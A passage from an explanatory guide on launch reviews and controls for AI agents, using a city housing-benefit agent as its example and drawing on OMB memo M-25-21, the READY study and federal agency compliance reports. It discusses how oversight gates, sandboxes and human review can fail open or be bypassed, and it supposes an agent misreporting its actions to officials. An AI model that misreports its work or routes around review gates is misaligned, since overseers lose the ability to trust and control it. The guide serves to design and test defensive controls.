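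At the agent's normal rate of $25 an hour, the official would have more than three hours between the second warning and the cap, which is plenty of time to find out whether the agent is busy or broken. If it is busy, a manager could raise the cap for the day and record the reason, and the cap would return to $400 the next morning. In a loop that costs $90 an hour, the official would have about 53 minutes. In the $50,000 case, the official would have had about six seconds, so the cap has to work automatically.

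The city also needs a fallback for when the agent stops. Bain suggests switching to a simpler rule-based mode or to a person. A calculator with fixed rules could work out income from ordinary payslips, and officials could process the urgent cases by hand. The officials need a current list of these cases that doesn't depend on the agent, and enough practice to process a payment without it.

An attacker could use up the agent's budget so that it stops serving everyone else. The limit of $2 a case makes this harder. On a normal day, the attacker would need about 100 expensive fake applications to use up the spare $200, and officials would probably notice them. A separate reserve for urgent cases would keep the agent available to the families who need it most.

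Some agents are dangerous to switch off. An agent that controls a hospital's heating, for example, can't leave the boilers in whatever state they were in when it stopped. Its emergency stop and its spending cap should both return the boilers to a safe fixed setting and call an engineer. If nobody can design a fallback like this, the agent isn't ready to launch, because a network failure or an outage at the model's provider would interrupt it as suddenly as a cap would.

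## Running the launch review and handling exceptions

After a deployer has built and tested the controls, somebody has to decide in a launch review whether the agent goes live. They often make this decision under pressure, because the team has worked on the agent for months and its managers may already have announced a date. A fixed order of steps makes it harder to justify launching with a control missing.

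### The order of the steps

1. Confirm the triggers. The reviewers compare the inventory with the agent's actual accounts and tools, in case someone has added an email tool since the first draft.
2. Watch each gate work. For every gate that applies, a tester attempts the forbidden action in front of the reviewers. A policy document or a vendor's certificate isn't enough.
3. Decide the gates. Each one gets a pass, a fail or "not applicable". A single fail ends the review until the team has fixed the control or obtained a waiver.
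4. Weigh the remaining risk. The reviewers now discuss what the agent is worth, how many mistakes they expect and who would suffer from them.
5. Name the person who signs for that risk.
6. Write down what reopens the review.

Reviewers check the gates before discussing benefits because hearing about the benefits can make a missing control seem less serious. A department head who has just heard that the agent will clear a six-month backlog may regard an untested emergency stop as a detail.

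The signer should be the person accountable for the service, such as the head of the benefits office. A committee works less well because each member can later claim to have relied on the others. Someone who did not help build the agent should check the gates and send the signer written comments.

A new model, tool or permission should always reopen the review, at least for the gates it affects. The harness can enforce this by comparing the agent's model, prompt and tool list with the approved versions and blocking the agent from starting if they differ. Some suppliers update a model without changing its name, so the city should ask for a fixed version and rerun a few test cases every week.

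### Proving that a gate can block

Jarmak calls a control "compliance theater" when it looks the way a policy requires but doesn't reduce the risk. An approval step can unintentionally become this if no software checks the reviewer's decision before the action goes ahead.

Jarmak found such faults in her own systems. She had built a queue to hold certain actions for a person to review, but some components were missing, so scripts could bypass it. The link between the proposal the reviewer saw and the command the system ran was also weak. In another system, a check was supposed to block any code change until there was a reproducible fault to fix, but it blocked nothing when a separate program it depended on was missing. Engineers call this failing open. A check that fails closed would have blocked every change until somebody installed the program.

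To find these faults, Jarmak recommends testing the gate as an experiment. The tester works on a copy of the system, because a failed test on the live one could send a real family a refusal. They follow one proposed action all the way to its lasting effect, then break each thing the gate depends on and try again. The city could test its gate on refusals like this:

| What the tester does | Result needed to pass |
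|---|---|
| Has an official overrule the agent's refusal | No refusal letter leaves by any route |
| Leaves the case undecided for a week | The letter stays on hold |
| Changes the reasons after an official has approved them | The official has to approve the new version |
| Reuses yesterday's approval on another case | The software refuses it |
| Asks the agent to send the refusal through a different tool | The request fails |
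| Disconnects the database that holds officials' decisions | Every letter stays on hold |

Jarmak would also ask the reviewers which risk they think they are checking for. If officials believe their job is to spot fraud, but the city relies on them to notice a child missing from the calculation, the gate can pass every test in the table and still let through errors that harm households.

Her evidence comes from a few of her own systems, and she doesn't estimate how often gates fail in these ways. But the test takes little effort, and the gate fails if even one letter gets out.

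### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the city tests the agent on 300 invented cases, and in every one its report to the official matches what it did. An agent that misreports 1% of cases would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300, so the city can say with 95% confidence only that the true misreporting rate is no higher than about 1%. At 400 cases a day, a 1% rate would mean four false reports a day, or 1,000 in a year of 250 working days.

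Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. The city needs about 3,000 clean trials to lower that limit to one case in a thousand. At the agent's usual $0.50 a case, those trials would cost $1,500. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, or six cases a day.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real work. If the agent handles each case much the same way every time, the city learns little more from 300 trials that repeat 30 cases ten times each than from 30 trials, and the failure rate could be almost 10%. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who choose the cases most likely to go wrong.

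The number of trials matters most when the result depends on a model or a person. A few lines of code that compare a payment with $300 give the same answer each time, so repeating the test 300 times adds almost nothing. For such controls, the tester should spend the time looking for other routes to the same action.

### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

How many of an agent's errors reach the public depends partly on how much of its work people review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing an agent together with its oversight policy, the rule for which cases go to a person. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, call the method READY.

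They tried it on 16 AI systems that audit patients' records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system judged 750 such cases and stated its confidence in each answer. The oversight policy accepted confident answers and sent the rest to a clinician.

1. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system. They picked the one that needed the least human review while reaching 81% correct answers, five points above the real target of 76%.
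2. They fixed the threshold and applied it to the other 375 cases.
3. A system qualified only if the lower limit of its result, at 95% confidence, was at least 76%.

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a clinician. Its confidence ratings took only five values, which left few thresholds to choose from. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9% of cases, and scored 76.2%, but it failed because its lower limit was 72.5%.

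Accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much review a model needed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

The five-point margin was essential. Across all the targets tested, 95% of the policies qualified with the margin and only 46% without it. A threshold that just reaches a target on one set of cases will often miss it on the next. A team that fails also can't adjust the threshold and try the same cases again, because it would then be fitting the policy to the test. For the same reason, the city should use new files whenever it repeats its planted-error test.

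The main weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. They calculated that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna would need 89%. A deployer therefore has to measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on a result like this.

A target of 76% would be far too low for housing benefit, and the city sends every refusal to an official however confident the agent is. But where the law lets the agent grant benefit on its own, the method could help the city decide which grants an official should check.

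READY also distinguishes between changes that need a new test and changes that don't. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the deployer can recalculate from existing records. If the definition of a correct answer changes, the deployer can often rescore the saved runs. The deployer needs to run the agent again if there is a new model, new tools or a different kind of case.

### The rule for United States federal agencies

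United States federal agencies have had to apply minimum requirements of this kind. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set out the current rule on 3 April 2025. Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it as memorandum M-25-21. It replaced a Biden administration policy but kept many of its safeguards.

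The trigger is whether a use of AI is "high-impact". It is if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
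- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

A use can still be high-impact when a person oversees the decision. Vought also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants, detecting fraud against government services and deciding applications for federal benefits. A federal version of the housing-benefit agent would be on the list, though the memorandum doesn't bind cities.

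Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use:

1. Test it before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions.
2. Complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in development must review it, and the person accepting the risk must sign it.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects after launch.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
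6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days to document these practices for both existing and new systems. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. This makes compliance a hard gate, although several of the practices, such as "suitable" oversight, are too vague to serve as one. An agency can also do pre-deployment testing without setting a pass mark. The seven practices don't mention sandboxes or spend limits. Agencies authorise the security of their information systems through a separate process.

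The minimum practices don't apply to the intelligence agencies, and the whole memorandum excludes AI in national security systems. Pilot programs are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, the agency lets people opt in or out where possible, and it still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular application. They must first determine in writing, from a risk assessment of that system, that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. They can't delegate this power. They have to recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary with the justification.

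### What happened on 3 April 2026

Federal agencies responded to the deadline with a mixture of real compliance, relabelling and silence, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The news site contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with the AI use inventories they must publish.

| Agency | What it did | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
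| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short | Nothing, by its own account |
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development | Nothing, by its own account, for 90 others |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short | Finished monitoring plans and an independent review for its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Any information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
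| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Some of the practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft assistants as not high-impact | A reply to the reporters |

The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation neither replied nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security agents were using a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept that as an excuse, because everybody had known the date for a year.

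Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The tool didn't need a waiver, because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

Requiring agencies to discontinue noncompliant tools by a deadline did make some of them withdraw tools, which a recommendation might not have achieved. It is harder to tell how well the remaining tools comply, because most of the evidence is self-reported. The reclassifications may also be correct, since a general writing assistant probably isn't the principal basis for many decisions. But reclassifying a tool exempts it from all seven practices, while a waiver covers only the practices it names and the agency has to justify it, so an agency that wants to avoid work has little reason to ask for a waiver.

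### When an agency decides that its tool doesn't count

The definition became more important in August 2026, when the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applied it to hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) advised agencies that several common uses are generally not high-impact. OPM wants agencies to hire faster, and puts the average time to hire at 87 days, against a target of 80. It also thinks agencies have read the high-impact standard too cautiously.

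The uses Kupor lists include drafting job announcements and checking files before a job offer. They also include screening résumés, as long as the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Kupor's test is whether the official or the AI supplies the justification for the decision. If an official reads the application, judges it against the requirements and gives reasons that cite the application, the justification comes from the official. If officials approve the AI's output without checking the application, or just repeat the AI's reasons, the use is high-impact even though a person signed.

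Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that, under them, a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets the job, without having to meet the minimum practices (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026).

Kupor's test is sensible in principle, and it resembles the European court's question of whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score. But the test depends on officials reviewing applications independently, and once an agency declares a tool not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to test it. Kupor asks for enough sampling and quality checks to justify relying on a tool that screens résumés, but he sets no minimum. His model form also commits the agency to reconsider if an audit shows that the review isn't working as documented. The agency could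 use a planted-error test to check whether it is.

The Small Business Administration shows what can happen without a working process. In April it was one of several agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them and had never convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general also found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans.

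Managers argued that the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and fraud detection is on Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. In May, Congress's audit office, GAO, had already recommended that the agency set up procedures for reporting its AI uses. Agencies have to report pilots as well as finished systems, as FedScoop noted.

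### How gates erode

In most of these cases, the agencies found ways around a requirement or let it lapse without anyone abolishing it. A company or a city could easily do the same.

Reclassification is easiest when the team that runs a tool also decides its category. Someone outside the team should make that decision and record which facts would reverse it. For example, the city might exempt an agent that only drafts letters, as long as it never drafts a refusal.

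**Pilots** can go on indefinitely because "limited scale and duration" doesn't specify a number. An agent that handled 400 cases a day would decide 100,000 applications in a year-long pilot. The city should set an end date and a maximum number of cases, perhaps six weeks and 500 households, and have the harness stop the agent when it reaches either. The pilot should still have to pass the gates, because families in a pilot can also lose their homes.

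**Paper compliance** results when reviewers only check that somebody has filled in a form. Repeating one randomly chosen demonstration each quarter would reveal more than rereading the forms.

Staff cuts can undo a gate even when everyone still supports it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. The city's gate on refusals depends on three officials having 20 minutes for each case. If the city loses one and can't find a replacement, it should reopen the review, just as it would for a new model. Otherwise the remaining officials will have to hurry, and the review sheet will still show a pass.

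An exception can also be so broad that it replaces the rule. A prohibition that one official can lift is closer to a default than to a hard gate. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) describes experts' alarm that the new policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement and even allow prohibited uses.

### What a sound waiver contains

Some exceptions are still necessary, but Jarmak warns that if they leave no lasting record, the gate becomes optional whenever people are under pressure.

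Suppose a flood leaves 900 households in urgent need of housing payments. The city has just connected the agent to a new payment system, and nobody has tested the emergency stop since. A waiver for this case should have four parts:

- **A named owner.** The head of the benefits office answers for anything that goes wrong because of the missing test. Someone outside the project grants the waiver, so the people who want to launch can't excuse themselves.
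- **A substitute control.** An official releases each batch of payments by hand. This prevents the same harm as the emergency stop, because no money leaves without a person. A promise to monitor the agent closely would not.
- **An expiry date.** The waiver lasts 14 days, and the agent's payment credential expires at the same time. If everyone forgets about the waiver, the agent stops paying.
- **Publication.** The city posts a summary that names the gate, the reason, the substitute and the end date. It can hold back details that would help an attacker until it has fixed the problem.

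M-25-21 covers some of this. It requires publication and puts one official in charge, but it doesn't require a substitute control, and an agency can recertify the same waiver every year indefinitely. Kupor's model text for hiring tools is better here because it has spaces for compensating controls, scope and duration, and requires a reassessment whenever the tool or its use changes materially.

Someone more senior should have to approve a second renewal of a waiver. By then the city has probably decided that it can operate without the control, and it should either change the gate openly or withdraw the agent. The city shouldn't grant a waiver unless a substitute prevents the same harm. It also can't waive a legal duty, such as the European requirement for a person to decide.

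### The housing-benefit agent's review sheet

By the day of the review, a tester who didn't build the agent has run every demonstration on invented households. All six triggers are present, so every gate applies.

| Gate | Evidence | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of code | Eleven attempts to break the sandbox's rules, and one ordinary case | The sandbox blocked all eleven, and the ordinary case finished | Pass |
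| Limited access | Old credentials, a forbidden change of account number, an unlisted tool and a search for live keys | Every system refused, and the search found no keys | Pass |
| Human decision | 100 planted errors among 1,000 old files, and 25 refusals that an official overruled | Officials caught 60 errors, above the minimum of 55, but five of the 25 refusal letters went out | **Fail** |
| Audit trail | Ten actions to reconstruct, and one altered entry in a copy of the log | The reviewer reconstructed all ten in time, and the checking program reported the altered entry | Pass |
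| Spend limit | Twenty cases at once under a $1 cap, and dummy payments above each limit | Spending stopped at $0.95, and no excess payment went through | Pass |
| Emergency stop | An official from the duty rota stopped 20 running cases | The last action came six seconds later, and no held payment left | Pass |

The five letters went out because the gate failed open. Before sending a letter, the city's mailing program looks up the official's decision in the case system. While the lookup was working, the program held back all 20 refusals that officials had overruled. The tester then disconnected the case system and tried five more. The program found no decisions and sent all five letters. Years earlier, a programmer had written it to send letters when it found no decision, so that they wouldn't pile up during an outage.

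The program has to hold any refusal for which it can't find an official's decision. Once the programmers have made this change, the tester will repeat every attempt to get past the refusal gate, including the one with the case system disconnected. The officials don't have to repeat the planted-error test, because their part of the review hasn't changed.

The head of the benefits office asks for a waiver because the programmers are busy for the next month. The reviewers reject the request because nothing else would stop a wrong refusal from reaching a family during an outage. They suggest switching off the mailing program for refusals and having a clerk check each decision before posting the letter by hand. At two minutes a letter, 60 refusals a day would take two hours. The agent could then launch without a waiver if the tester confirms that the program stays off after a restart and that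 nothing else sends the letters automatically.

The lines for the remaining risk and the signature stay blank until one of these solutions passes. The head of the benefits office must then decide whether to sign and accept about 300 wrong refusals a year.
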